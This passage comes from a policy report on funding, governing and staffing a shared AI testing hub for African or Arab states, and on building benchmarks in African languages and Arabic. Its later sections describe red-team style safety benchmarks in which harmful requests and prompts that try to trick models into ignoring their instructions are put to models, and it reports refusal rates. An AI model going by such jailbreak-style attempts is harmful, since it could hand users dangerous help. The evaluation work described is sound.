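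Outsiders can also join more formally. Germany became SESAME's first associate member in September 2026, the Jordanian news site Khaberni reported. A hub could offer a similar status to distant governments that want to pay and be consulted, but give them no vote on which products to test.

### What outside payers may want

Jordan provided SESAME's land and building, and an AI hub's host will probably offer premises too. In return, the host may want prestige and jobs for its citizens. If it owns an AI developer, it may also want lenient evaluations of that developer's products.

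Foreign aid pays for the Cape Town hub. The funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. They don't appear to have published the amount. The university planned the hub's work over three years, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). If the grant also lasts three years, the hub will need new money from about late 2028.

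The larger sums in coverage of the launch are for a separate project, the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. It has £2.75 million, including £1 million from the FCDO, according to Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*. IDRC gives roughly the same amount, more than 5 million Canadian dollars. The alliance is part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It will fund experiments to find out which AI tools have real effects in Africa and Asia, so it might pay for a randomised trial of the clinic assistant, though it wouldn't pay for the hub.

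An aid donor can end up funding both a product and the hub that tests it. The FCDO also backs a fund for AI companies run by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which offers grants of £100,000 to £250,000 over 15 to 18 months, according to Launch Base Africa's *UK backs new GSMA innovation fund for African AI startups* (2025). The clinic assistant's supplier could win one, and the FCDO would then be funding both the assistant and the hub. The largest grant would equal only about a tenth of the hub's annual budget.

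Some governments mainly want customers for their companies. The UAE launched a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which helps run it, can lend to governments that buy Emirati products and services. A year later, an official from the office said that more than 10% of the money was being deployed (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries*, 2026). If the same initiative paid for a hub in Nairobi, the hub might have to judge a product that Kenya was buying with an Emirati loan.

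Foundations usually fund particular themes. A foundation that cares about child health might pay generously for tests of AI assistants for clinics and nothing for tests of a program that decides who gets a bank loan. The hub can accept money for a theme, but it should not let the foundation choose which products are tested.

Developers can pay fees, as laboratories do to SADCAS, the southern African accreditation body. At an assumed $50,000 per product, 12 tests would bring in $600,000, or 20% of the budget. But a developer wants its report to be quick and favourable, and may take its next product to another laboratory if the report is neither.

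Equipment vendors may offer the hub computing. In Kigali, Cassava Technologies has given seed funding to the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation and supplies its computing, Zawya reported. The foundation plans computing grants for 25,000 innovators, some of whom might later become Cassava's customers. That arrangement suits a training body better than a testing hub. A gift of all the hub's computing would save only 7% of its budget, and the hub might come to depend on a company whose products it has to test, as the UAE lab does with Cisco and Open Innovation AI.

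| Payer | What it can give | What it may want | A sensible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Premises, electricity, some cash | Prestige, jobs, leniency for its own developers | Fixed amounts in the host agreement |
| Member states | Regular income | Their own requests first | Payment doesn't buy a place in the queue |
| Foreign aid | Start-up costs, training, the reserve | Visible results within a few years; sometimes exports | No say over products that it also funds |
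| Foundations | Test sets in chosen fields | Work on their themes | Choice of theme but not of product |
| Developers | Fees for tests | A quick, favourable report | The same price whatever the result |
| Equipment vendors | Servers, software, cloud credit | Future customers, a good reference | No exclusive use, and freedom to test rivals with other tools |

### The large AI funds

African institutions have announced far larger sums for AI than a hub would need, but mostly for other purposes. The Africa AI Council's proposed AI Fund for Africa has four parts, according to THD:

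- $500 million to invest in other funds that specialise in AI
- $200 million for investing alongside others
- $200 million for innovation challenges
- $100 million for technical assistance and project support.

These four parts add up to $1 billion, although THD's headline gives $2.5 billion. The strategy's $1.5 billion estimate for energy infrastructure may explain the difference. None of the four parts is for testing, and THD reported no committed money. A year of the hub's work would cost 3% of the technical assistance part, so the Council could add testing without redesigning the fund.

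The announcement of the AI Leaders Collective does not mention the fund. Africapreneurs reported that the Collective will work in short sprints, each on one question from the Council's six working groups, which include investment and governance. One sprint could examine who should pay for testing. If the fund ever supports a hub, any rule that keeps the Council's Google and Microsoft members out of testing decisions should also cover the fund's grants and the member from the telecoms company Orange.

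An earlier promise gives reason for caution. In April 2025, leaders at a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion fund for start-ups, internet connections and digital infrastructure (Katusiime, *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund*). Nine months later, the fund remained largely on paper, according to News Ghana. In November 2026, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another fund of $10 billion (Whitehead 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

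The bank and the UN Development Programme have gone further with their own initiative. They aim to raise $1 billion a year for ten years and reach 20 countries by the end of 2027, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. They plan mainly to coordinate other people's capital. allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) lists trust as one of the initiative's five priorities. A testing hub would fit there and would need 0.3% of the annual target.

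The East African Community's ministers have also committed their states to a regional AI fund, which would help local products move from pilot to market, according to iAfrica's *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund*. Such a fund has reason to pay for tests, since it needs to know whether a product works before investing in it. But after investing it would want the product to pass, so it should pay the hub a fixed sum each year, agreed before anyone knows which companies it will back.

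### Safeguards against capture

A funder has captured the hub when staff start to avoid results the funder would dislike. This can happen without any threats, because staff know who pays them.

The simplest protection is a cap on any one payer's share of the hub's annual income, for example 30%. The hub should count connected payers as one. An Emirati ministry, the Abu Dhabi Exports Office and G42 would then share one cap, as would a company and its charity.

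A strict ceiling on one donor's share could also keep the hub from opening. Suppose a donor offers $2 million and everyone else together pledges $700,000. Under a 30% ceiling, the hub can accept only $300,000 from the donor, for a total of $1 million. Under a 60% ceiling, it can accept $1.05 million, for a total of $1.75 million. The founders could start at 60% and lower the ceiling to 30% by the fifth year, provided they put the timetable in the founding text, because the main donor will have a lot of leverage if it is negotiated later.

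The hub should publish each grant agreement within a month of signing, including the amount, term, conditions and any equipment or staff provided. Journalists and rival suppliers can then check whether a test followed a donation. As a related precedent, the organisers of the Africa Public Interest AI Council have promised that its members will decide its positions independently of funders and publish their conclusions.

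Fees need the most careful rules. The supplier should pay a published price in full before testing starts, and should not be able to withdraw the product to prevent a bad report. If a supplier pays the full $50,000 again for each retest, the hub earns more from products that fail. The hub could include one retest in the original price and charge only the marking cost for later ones, and it should never tie staff bonuses to fee income.

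## How neighbouring states take part

Governments can choose separately whether to join a neighbour's testing centre and whether to use it, so the founders have to decide what each kind of participant may ask for and what it owes in return. If the hub opened in Nairobi, for example, Uganda might want to buy the clinic assistant, Tanzania might supply Swahili-speaking clinicians, and Burundi might not have decided how much to be involved.

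### Four levels of participation

| Level | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Attend open meetings, read published reports, comment on draft methods | Name a contact |
| User of results | Buy tests and get the full reports, including confidential parts | Sign confidentiality terms, pay for tests, tell the hub about failures in use |
| Contributor of data and staff | Sit on the technical committee, place staff at the hub, reuse the test cases it helped to write | Supply lawful data and qualified people, keep test cases secret |
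| Voting member | Elect the board, set yearly priorities, approve the budget, request tests | Pay a yearly contribution, answer the hub's questions on time, give notice before leaving |

If Burundi observed, Uganda bought tests and Tanzania contributed clinicians, Kenya would be the only voting member, and the hub would be a Kenyan laboratory with foreign customers. The founders should recruit at least two or three other voting members before the hub opens.

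States don't have to move up from one level to the next. A country with little money but many good translators might remain a contributor for years. If it later became a voting member, the hub could deduct the value of the translators' work from the country's dues. This would reduce the dues only a little, because writing and marking 500 cases in one language costs about $20,000, while the smallest of six states would owe $236,000 a year under the contribution formula.

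The hub can publish most of its results and still give states a reason to pay, because paying states choose the products, languages and deadlines. Uganda's finance ministry may ask why it should pay for reports that Burundi can read for free. If Uganda pays, it can have the assistant tested in Luganda, which a published report on Swahili wouldn't cover.

### The steps to joining

A government starts by naming an official as its focal point. After a workshop on making its own focal points more effective, SADCAS (2024), the accreditation body in Botswana that serves 14 southern African states, concluded that supervisors needed to understand the role and give it resources, and that focal points needed to set aside time for it every month. An AI hub could ask for a letter of appointment, signed by the official's superior, that reserves perhaps one day a week for the work. It could also ask for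 a deputy. If the focal point works in the digital ministry, the deputy should come from the health ministry, which will buy the clinic assistant.

The data and confidentiality terms come next. They need to cover both the supplier's secrets that Uganda's ministry will receive and any Ugandan patients' records that the hub receives. They should specify who may open each file, how soon each side must report a leak, and what the ministry may release if a journalist requests the report under Uganda's access-to-information law. The terms on patient records will probably take the longest to negotiate, but they can wait because the 500 benchmark cases describe invented patients. The ministry could sign the confidentiality terms in the first month and add an annex when a test requires patient records.

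Uganda can then second staff to the hub. A ministry with only two people who understand AI can hardly spare one for a year, but it might for the three months of a Luganda test. SADCAS trains new assessors in a similar way. They attend a briefing, watch an experienced assessor at work, discuss the visit and then have their competence evaluated. The ministry should keep the secondee's post open and continue to pay the salary, and the hub should cover living costs. Otherwise the hub will end up recruiting its members' best people.

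A ministry can propose a test in about a page, naming the product, the decision it has to make, the date and the languages. If the hub runs 12 tests a year, it could reserve four for requests from a single state. Always putting requests from several states first would let each test serve more people, but tests in Swahili would be chosen nearly every time, and a state whose main language isn't spoken in neighbouring states would never reach the top of the queue.

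The last step is to adopt the results in purchasing or regulation, but the ministry's lawyers should start on it first because it may take longer than all the other steps.

### Why a report has no legal force next door

Suppose the hub finds that the assistant misses 8% of emergencies described in Luganda. In Uganda, this finding counts only as expert advice from abroad. If the ministry's tender documents don't mention such tests, purchasing officers will normally have to judge bids by the listed criteria, and a supplier they reject because of the report could challenge the decision in court. Uganda's regulator can ban the assistant only if it finds that the product breaks a Ugandan rule, even if evaluators in Nairobi think it is unsafe.

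The simplest solution is to add a sentence to the tender documents. The ministry could require a test report, less than 12 months old and from the hub or an equally competent laboratory, showing that in both Luganda and Swahili the version on offer refers at least 95% of patients with a danger sign. Accepting other competent laboratories prevents the hub from becoming a monopoly. Specifying the version on offer stops a supplier from submitting a report on an earlier one.

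A general regulation would cover more purchases but is harder to write. If it cites the hub's method as of a certain date, it will soon be obsolete. If it cites whatever method the hub currently uses, the hub's board can in effect change Ugandan law without asking parliament. One compromise is to let the minister approve each new version by public notice. Foreign donors also pay for many clinic programmes and often apply their own purchasing rules, so the hub would need to persuade them to add the same requirement to their tenders.

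Mutual recognition can spare a supplier from repeating a test in every country. States can recognise a laboratory's competence, the numbers it reports or the certificate based on those numbers. Kenya and Uganda could accept each other's numbers even if Kenya required 95% of referrals to be correct and Uganda 90%. If they accepted each other's certificates, they would also need to agree on a pass mark or tolerate the difference, and this could take years.

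Accreditation bodies already recognise each other's judgements of competence. For laboratories, they did this through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which admitted an accreditor only after colleagues from other countries had examined its work. Evaluators made a preliminary visit in 2014 to SADCAS, the accreditation service for the Southern African Development Community (SADC), and raised 14 points (SADC, 2021). In 2015 they watched its staff assess laboratories in Zambia and Botswana and raised nine more. SADCAS dealt with these and gained recognition for testing and calibration that autumn.

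On 1 January 2026 the Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers, and it has a single recognition arrangement (NATA, *A Milestone for Global Accreditation*, 2025). Existing accreditations remain valid, according to Singapore's accreditor, SAC (2026).

Recognition gives a regulator a good reason not to retest products that cross borders, though SADC goes further and says it removes the need for retesting. The parties to the arrangement are accreditors, so a regulator can still demand a local test.

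A hub could seek accreditation as a testing laboratory, which would help a Ugandan official defend relying on its report. But accreditation covers only particular methods. When SADCAS accredited the food laboratory of Manzini, in Eswatini, its representative stressed that this was "not a blanket accreditation", according to SADCAS's newsletter, *The Pioneer* (2026). A hub accredited for its Swahili test could not claim accreditation for a Luganda one. Accreditors also have much to learn about AI, and the same newsletter advises African accreditation bodies to train assessors who can judge how an organisation validates it.

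States can also check whether two laboratories agree before they accept each other's results. Medical laboratories do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends them all the same samples. In July 2026 Mozambique's National Institute of Health became the first body SADCAS has accredited to run such schemes. For AI, the hub and a university laboratory in Dar es Salaam could both test the same version of the assistant. If each uses its own 500 emergency cases and the true miss rate is 3%, chance alone can make their results differ by about two percentage points, so results of 3% and 5% would prove little. If they mark the same replies to the same cases, any gap comes from the marking, which is easier to correct.

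### SADCAS: one accreditor for 14 states

SADCAS is the closest precedent for a shared hub, because 14 states use one technical body, which one of them hosts. It serves countries that have no accreditor of their own, which excludes South Africa and Mauritius.

Experts from the region proposed SADCAS in 1996 and spent about ten years developing the model and getting governments and foreign accreditors to accept it. States named their focal points in 2004 and 2005, before the organisation legally existed. It registered in Botswana in December 2005, hired its first staff in 2008 and began work in October 2009. It gained international recognition 19 years after the proposal, by which time it had been accrediting laboratories for six years. South Africa's accreditor trained its staff under a partnership agreement, and Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, paid for the evaluation. An AI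 hub could look for a similar partner among the established AI institutes.

SADCAS draws its mandate from an annex to SADC's trade protocol, and SADC's ministers recognise it as an institution of the community, but it is legally a non-profit company. It draws its board from its general assembly, which includes representatives of the focal points. SADCAS's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2026) lists eight directors, only one of whom comes from Botswana. The chairman is South African and brings expertise from a country that doesn't need the service. Tanzania, the largest user, has no one on the board. An AI hub should probably avoid leaving its largest user off the board, since the board would decide which products to test first.

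The focal points are mostly officials in trade ministries and standards bodies, and nine of the 14 countries have two. They promote accreditation, market SADCAS and link it to laboratories in their own countries. SADCAS spent 144,123 pula on them in 2024/25, roughly $10,000 and about a third of 1% of its costs. This doesn't seem to include their salaries, which their own governments would pay. PTB paid for their annual meeting in November 2024, according to SADCAS's *18th NAFP Annual Meeting*. Covering 14 countries for so little money is impressive, but the low spending helps explain why focal points struggle to find time for the job.

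SADCAS's income that year was 42.5 million pula, or roughly $3 million, and it had 23 staff, so it is about the size of the AI hub budgeted above. Fees brought in 85% of the income, and governments and other donors gave the rest. It broke even before tax. However, the amount clients owed it rose from 3.8 million to 10.2 million pula, and it set aside 1.2 million for debts they might never pay. After 15 years, SADCAS still expects governments to support it until it can cover its own costs, and it has a plan for remaining sustainable after 2027. An AI hub will probably need public money for at least as long, because laboratories have to renew their accreditation, while a supplier may buy only one test.

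Neighbours make heavy use of SADCAS. Botswana, the host country, had 10 of the 47 accredited facilities in 2015, and its share had fallen to 11% by March 2025.

| Country | Accredited facilities, November 2015 | Accreditations, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana (host) | 10 | 36 |
| Tanzania | 13 | 101 |
| Zimbabwe | 13 | 47 |
| Namibia | 5 | 36 |
| Zambia | 2 | 28 |
| Malawi | 0 | 20 |
| Eswatini | 1 | 14 |
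| Mozambique | 1 | 13 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 0 | 11 |
| All others | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 326 |

The totals for 2025 are approximate because the country figures add up to 326, but SADCAS also gives totals of 336 and 346. The shares hardly change whichever total is right.

Half of SADCAS's accreditations are for medical laboratories, and SADCAS credits much of the growth to its work with Tanzania's health ministry and the ministry's funding partners. This work explains Tanzania's lead and suggests that one committed ministry with money can matter more to a hub's early use than a dozen focal points. But many potential clients still don't use the service. Only 26 of Zambia's 534 working laboratories have formal accreditation, according to *Advancing local and regional laboratory accreditation capacity* by UKHSA, the British health agency that is helping Zambia train assessors.

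Participation is weakest in the French-speaking countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Comoros have about 40% of the population that SADCAS serves but fewer than 4% of its accreditations. Of SADCAS's 208 technical assessors, 13 can work in French and seven in Portuguese. None of the three countries appears on the attendance list for the focal points' 2024 meeting. Weak laboratories and low demand may explain part of this gap. SADCAS has since hired a French-speaking assessor, accepts applications in French and Portuguese, and held a workshop in Lubumbashi in April 2026. An AI hub that worked only in English would probably also have low participation from French-speaking countries, even if it tested products in French.

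Travel and living costs normally make up 45–60% of the price of accreditation, so SADCAS trains assessors in the countries with the most clients. With help from Africa CDC, it trained 20 medical assessors in each of Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, as well as others from ten more countries. The AI hub can test software remotely, but it would have the same reason to train markers where people speak the languages being tested.

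### The Gulf centre

According to SMIIC's *GCC Accreditation Center*, the Gulf governments created the Gulf Accreditation Center in Riyadh partly to help apply common Gulf rules for products. Such rules make a shared technical body much more useful, because laboratories in Kuwait and Bahrain check products against the same requirement. An AI hub would lack this advantage, because the states that might share it have no common rule on how often an AI clinic assistant may miss an emergency.

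According to ILAC, the centre gained international recognition for testing in 2016, calibration and inspection in 2018, and medical testing in 2021. A hub could likewise start with one kind of test that it does well and add others later.

In April 2025 the centre's board met in Kuwait and approved its internal regulation and accounts, according to GSO (2025), the Gulf's standards organisation. The centre also opened a branch in Oman that month (Muscat Daily, 2025). The branch works alongside Oman's accreditation office, trains its employees, helps Omani bodies through international procedures and develops evaluators, according to the Oman Observer. Such a branch can do more than a part-time focal point but costs more. It would suit an AI hub whose members already have their own testing units, as the UAE does. Most of the African states that might join have none, so they are more like SADCAS's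 clients.

ILAC lists the centre as serving the six GCC states and Yemen, which is not a GCC member. A Gulf institution can therefore include a much poorer neighbour, though it isn't clear how many Yemeni laboratories use the centre.

### Cooperation on AI so far

Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo support Africa Umoja AI, an initiative that GSMA and its partners announced in Abuja on 24 July (GSMA, 2026). Governments, researchers and companies will share data, expertise and good practice to build AI that works in African languages. The partners include the five countries' digital ministries and the technology companies Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. The initiative, also called ATLAS Umoja, grew out of Nigeria's national language programme, according to tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026).

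The five governments belong to three regional economic communities and needed no treaty to start, so Umoja is a good example of how states can contribute data. Its purpose is to build AI models, though, which makes it a poor example for testing. If the hub took its Luganda or Swahili test cases from Umoja's shared data, developers might already have trained their models on them. The hub could still use Umoja's network of translators if it kept its own test cases secret.

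African governments are also used to agreeing on joint positions, through the African Telecommunications Union, before they negotiate at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They can settle a joint position in a few meetings because each state keeps its own vote afterwards. Accepting a hub's test results is a bigger commitment, because a government may then have to refuse a product it wanted to buy. The AU and the ITU have had an agreement since 7 September 2026, but it is between the two organisations, so a ministry that wanted to rely on a hub's report would still need a basis in its own law or tender rules.

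Kenya also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the network of government AI institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's 2024 mission statement describes a forum for technical cooperation and does not provide for votes or dues. It does not make Kenya a representative of East Africa, so Uganda gains nothing automatically from Kenya's membership.

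Kenya could still share a lot informally. It could include a Ugandan and a Tanzanian evaluator in its delegation, pass on methods that aren't confidential and suggest neighbours' languages for the network's multilingual joint tests. If the hub were in Nairobi, its staff could do much of this as part of their ordinary work, but a hub in Kigali would need a written arrangement with Kenya.

### What may keep states away

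Many African states belong to several regional communities. Tanzania is in both the EAC and SADC, and the Democratic Republic of Congo is in those two and the Central African community. If two communities each set up a hub, both would bill Tanzania, and the same few officials would attend both sets of meetings. The simplest solution is to let any state join a hub, whichever community sponsors it. SADCAS already accredits facilities in Burundi and Uganda, which don't belong to SADC.

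Rivalry is harder to design around, because several governments want their country to be known as the region's centre for AI. Those that don't host the hub may prefer a small national laboratory to membership of a neighbour's hub. Giving them real responsibilities helps. Tanzania could lead the Swahili work and a Ugandan could chair the board, as a South African chairs SADCAS. The hub still needs one director who can settle disputes, or each state will end up running its part separately.

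Some neighbouring states also share a language. Chichewa is the main language of Malawi, and people in Zambia and Mozambique speak it too, under the name Nyanja. All three governments would benefit from a test in it, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay. The hub could prevent this by offering the test to all three at once, each for a third of the price. Each state would still need to add some cases, because nurses in Malawi mix the language with English and those in Mozambique mix it with Portuguese.

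Governments may also distrust each other over data. Uganda might reasonably worry that Kenyan officials could read its patients' records, or see a list of weaknesses in a system that Ugandan hospitals use. The host agreement deals with part of this problem. Members can also start with tests that need no sensitive data, and move to patient records only after a year or two without leaks. A state that refuses to share any records can still buy tests, though the hub will have less information about its patients.

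In the Arab world, the difficulty is unequal wealth. Average income in Qatar is more than 100 times that in Yemen. A Gulf state could pay for a whole hub and offer free tests to Sudan, Yemen and Mauritania. They would probably accept, and the hub would do useful work, but they would have little influence over what it tested. A hub built around Gulf customers might favour government chatbots in Gulf Arabic over clinic assistants for people who speak Sudanese Arabic. One remedy is to give every member an equal vote on priorities and reserve a third of the tests for the poorer states. Gulf governments might then ask why they should pay for a hub they don't control, so the poorer states need something to offer in return, such as clinicians who speak the dialects of people Gulf companies want to serve.

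### Signs that neighbours really use the hub

The share of tests that non-host states request is the most obvious measure, but it needs a baseline. If eight members used the hub equally, the seven neighbours would request 87.5% of the tests. If Kenya, as host, requested six of the 12 tests in a year, the neighbours' share would be 50%, and Kenya would be using the hub seven times as much as the average neighbour. SADCAS does well by this measure, with about 89% of its accreditations outside Botswana. A few requests can change the percentage a lot in a small hub, so the members should calculate it over three years.

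They could publish a few other figures each year:

- the number of member states that requested at least one test in the past three years
- the median wait for the host's requests and for everyone else's
- the share of evaluators who come from outside the host country, and the number of secondees who returned to their jobs
- the share of tests in languages that the host doesn't use
- the share of contributions that members paid on time.

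The host could artificially improve the main figure by asking a friendly neighbour to submit its requests, so the hub should record which ministry will use each report to make a decision.

That record also helps produce the most useful measure, the number of purchases, licences and refusals outside the host country that relied on a report. The focal points could collect it by asking each ministry, six months after a test, what it decided and whether the report affected the decision. If Uganda requests five tests but signs all five purchase contracts before the reports arrive, counting requests would make it look like one of the hub's most active members, even though the tests changed nothing for its nurses and patients.

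## Building tests in African languages and Arabic

The hub's 500 cases for the clinic assistant are in Swahili. Uganda's ministry also wants a Luganda set, and a ministry in Sudan or Morocco would want one in the Arabic its nurses use. A badly made test set is hard to recognise from its scores. If the assistant gets 60% in Luganda, either the assistant or the test could be at fault.

### Languages and dialects

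People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, so any hub has to choose which ones to test. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), by a group from the research community Masakhane, sorts them by how ready they are for safety benchmarks. The group started with the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages, and added Nigerian Pidgin. They rated 15 of these 58 languages as fully ready (including Swahili and Nyanja), ten as mostly ready and 33 as emerging (including Luganda). All other African languages went into a fourth group that needs basic support first.

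The ratings combine the amount of text on the web, a model's translation scores, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. Uganda had no such policy, which may have lowered Luganda's rating but doesn't show how well a model understands the language. The ratings also show where testing is easiest, which isn't always where people need it most. Across 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found that models did better in languages with more web text, with Swahili at the top and Wolof near the bottom. Nurses working in Luganda therefore have more reason to want a test than nurses working in Swahili.

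The number of African languages that AI models support depends on how support is defined. Wikipedia, a common source of training text, has editions in 53 African languages, but many are tiny. Developers' lists of supported languages can be incomplete. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in ten languages, and the developer of one officially listed only English, although the model could reply in others. Azime and colleagues wrote to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in many languages and recorded whether it replied in the same one. It usually did in Swahili but often failed or switched to English in Oromo, Tigrinya and Bambara. A hub could repeat this check on a new model in an afternoon, before it pays anyone to write test cases.

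Even a well-supported language like Swahili varies from place to place. In Kenya, *homa* often means a cold, while in Tanzania it usually means a fever. An assistant that learned mostly from Kenyan text could underestimate a Tanzanian child's illness, and a test written only in Nairobi would not reveal the problem.

The differences are larger in Arabic. Children from Morocco to Oman learn Modern Standard Arabic at school, and newspapers and officials use it, but families speak dialects at home. The standard word for fever is *ḥummā*. An Egyptian mother is more likely to say *sukhūniyya*, and a Moroccan mother *skhāna*. A test in Modern Standard Arabic would suit a program that summarises doctors' letters, but it would probably overrate one that nurses use when talking to parents. Azime and colleagues rate Egyptian Arabic as fully ready, Tunisian as mostly ready and Moroccan as emerging. Sudanese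 Arabic isn't in any of these groups.

Canada's AI institute had a similar problem with Cantonese. Machine translation kept mixing in Mandarin, and Cantonese has no single standard spelling. The institute settled on the Hong Kong variety in traditional characters, and a native speaker heavily corrected the translations. An Arabic or Swahili test set should likewise name its dialect, script and country, so that readers don't take a result in Egyptian Arabic to cover Arabic in general.

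### Writing the cases or translating them

Translation is the cheaper way to make a Luganda test set, and it lets the hub compare the same cases across languages. But it also carries over English phrasing and assumptions. A literal translator might turn "the baby is running a temperature" into a sentence about a baby who runs. Other cases are fluent but don't fit local conditions, such as one that expects the nurse to call an ambulance where none exists.

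Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough and that writers should adapt each prompt to its setting. English names in a translated prompt made it a mixed-language prompt. Differences in law can also change what a prompt tests. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian raters pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. The clinic cases would have a similar fault if the answers followed one country's referral rules and the assistant followed another's.

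The most careful recent attempt to separate these effects is by Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, a benchmark for seven African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Chichewa. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but its design would suit other subjects. For each language it has 986 prompts in five sets:

- 100 harmful requests translated from an English benchmark, with the Western setting kept
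- 100 harmless requests from the same benchmark, to catch models that refuse too much
- 100 harmful requests moved to an African setting before translation
- 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English about local situations, which translators then adapted to each language's region
- the same 343 in a mixture of English and the African language, for six of the seven languages.

Google's translation service wrote the first draft in every language except Yoruba, where it often dropped the marks on letters. A program then scored the quality of each translation from 0 to 1 to show the two translators for that language which ones to check most closely. The translators corrected the text and logged the errors.

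Models refused the locally adapted requests least often, so a benchmark of direct translations would have made the models look safer than they were. Part of this gap may exist because the adapted versions, as Akinode and colleagues note, contain more names and detail than the originals and so aren't exact equivalents. They also used GPT-5.2 to remove new requests that it refused easily, which made the remaining ones harder for that model in particular. A hub that used one supplier's model to remove easy clinic cases would put that supplier at a disadvantage.

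Nurses also mix languages. A Kenyan nurse might type *Mtoto ana fever tangu jana*, "the child has had a fever since yesterday". Akinode and colleagues had a language model write mixed-language prompts from three examples by a fluent speaker of each language, and people then corrected the prompts. Adding English helped the models understand the requests. An assistant could therefore score better on mixed sentences than on pure Swahili, so the hub should report the two scores separately.

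Buyers often can't tell how a dataset was made. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 safety datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French, counting each language in a dataset separately, which gave 25 language sets. In two of them, secondary descriptions implied that native speakers had written the material, but the makers' own papers described machine translation from English. The hub could avoid such confusion by recording who wrote each test case, in which language, and who corrected it. The audit also found that only four of the 25 language sets included mixed speech, all of them for African languages, and that none included Hausa in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some Hausa speakers use.

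For a Luganda set, I would not translate everything or write everything afresh.

The hub could have Ugandan clinicians write roughly 345 cases in Luganda and translate another 155 from the Swahili set. This split follows from the sample sizes worked out below.

### Second readers and a pilot

A second speaker should read every case without seeing the first one's answer. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

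κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each marked 10% of the assistant's replies as dangerous at random, they would agree on 82% of all replies (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The African datasets in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues vary widely on this measure. In AfriHate, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa but only 0.55 for Swahili, even though Swahili has more data and tools. In one Kenyan dataset it was 0.13. Some of the disagreement arises because people differ more over what is hateful than over whether a convulsing child needs a hospital. But if two paediatricians often disagree about a case, the hub should rewrite or drop it.

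Checks should cover each type of text. A 2026 benchmark described by Onuoha and colleagues used the same machine translation and checks for Hausa and Swahili. Conversations scored 93 in Hausa and 97 in Swahili. Policy texts scored 93 in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, below the benchmark's threshold. A translator who handles nurses' chat well may similarly do badly with a formal list of danger signs.

Spelling can distort a score even when the case and the answer are right. In Yoruba, *owó* means money and *ọwọ́* means hand, but many people type both as *owo*. Arabic writers often leave out the small sign called hamza. A program that compares the assistant's reply with the expected answer letter by letter would mark some correct replies wrong. The hub should list accepted spellings and include cases with the spellings nurses type.

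A pilot with about 50 cases can catch many of these faults. The hub would give the cases to a few nurses and two or three models, then look for unexpected results. If the nurses and the better models fail a case that a weak model passes, the agreed answer may be wrong. If Kenyan and Tanzanian nurses disagree on a case, its wording may be ambiguous. The hub also needs to test the wording of the instructions. In *IrokoBench* (2024), an older Gemini model's average score over 16 African languages ranged from about 48% to 60% depending on the wording of the prompt.

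The English version of a test is a useful check on the scoring program. On AfroBench-Lite, a small set of standard tasks, Azime and colleagues report that Llama 4 scored 11% on multiple-choice knowledge questions in English, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In English reading comprehension, they report 94% for a small Gemma model and 63% for the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. It seems more likely that the program misread many answers than that the models were so weak. Evaluators should investigate scores like these before they publish results for Luganda.

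### AI judges and the joint tests

Clinicians can mark all 500 replies, but this becomes expensive when the hub repeats the test in several languages after every update. The hub may then want to use another language model as the judge. Two joint tests by members of NAAIMES give some evidence on how well such judges work.

Nine members, including Kenya, took part in the Singapore-led multilingual test that Vij and colleagues describe. The test started with 699 English prompts from three public datasets, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, including Swahili, though some translations covered only part of the set. Singapore put the prompts to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge the replies.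 People at each institute then marked the replies in their own languages.

Human raters judged an average of 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's acceptable. Results were mostly a little worse outside English, and the models did worst when users tried to trick them. In Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably, and in some categories the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart. Both models are now old and each language had a single run, so these scores are a poor guide to current products. The Kenyan raters' notes will stay useful for longer. They found that the models sometimes answered Swahili questions in English, repeated the question, or gave part of a harmful answer before refusing.

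The AI judge and the human raters disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (19%) and Telugu (15%). Swahili wasn't among the six, but the judge still made obvious mistakes in it, such as marking a reply that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

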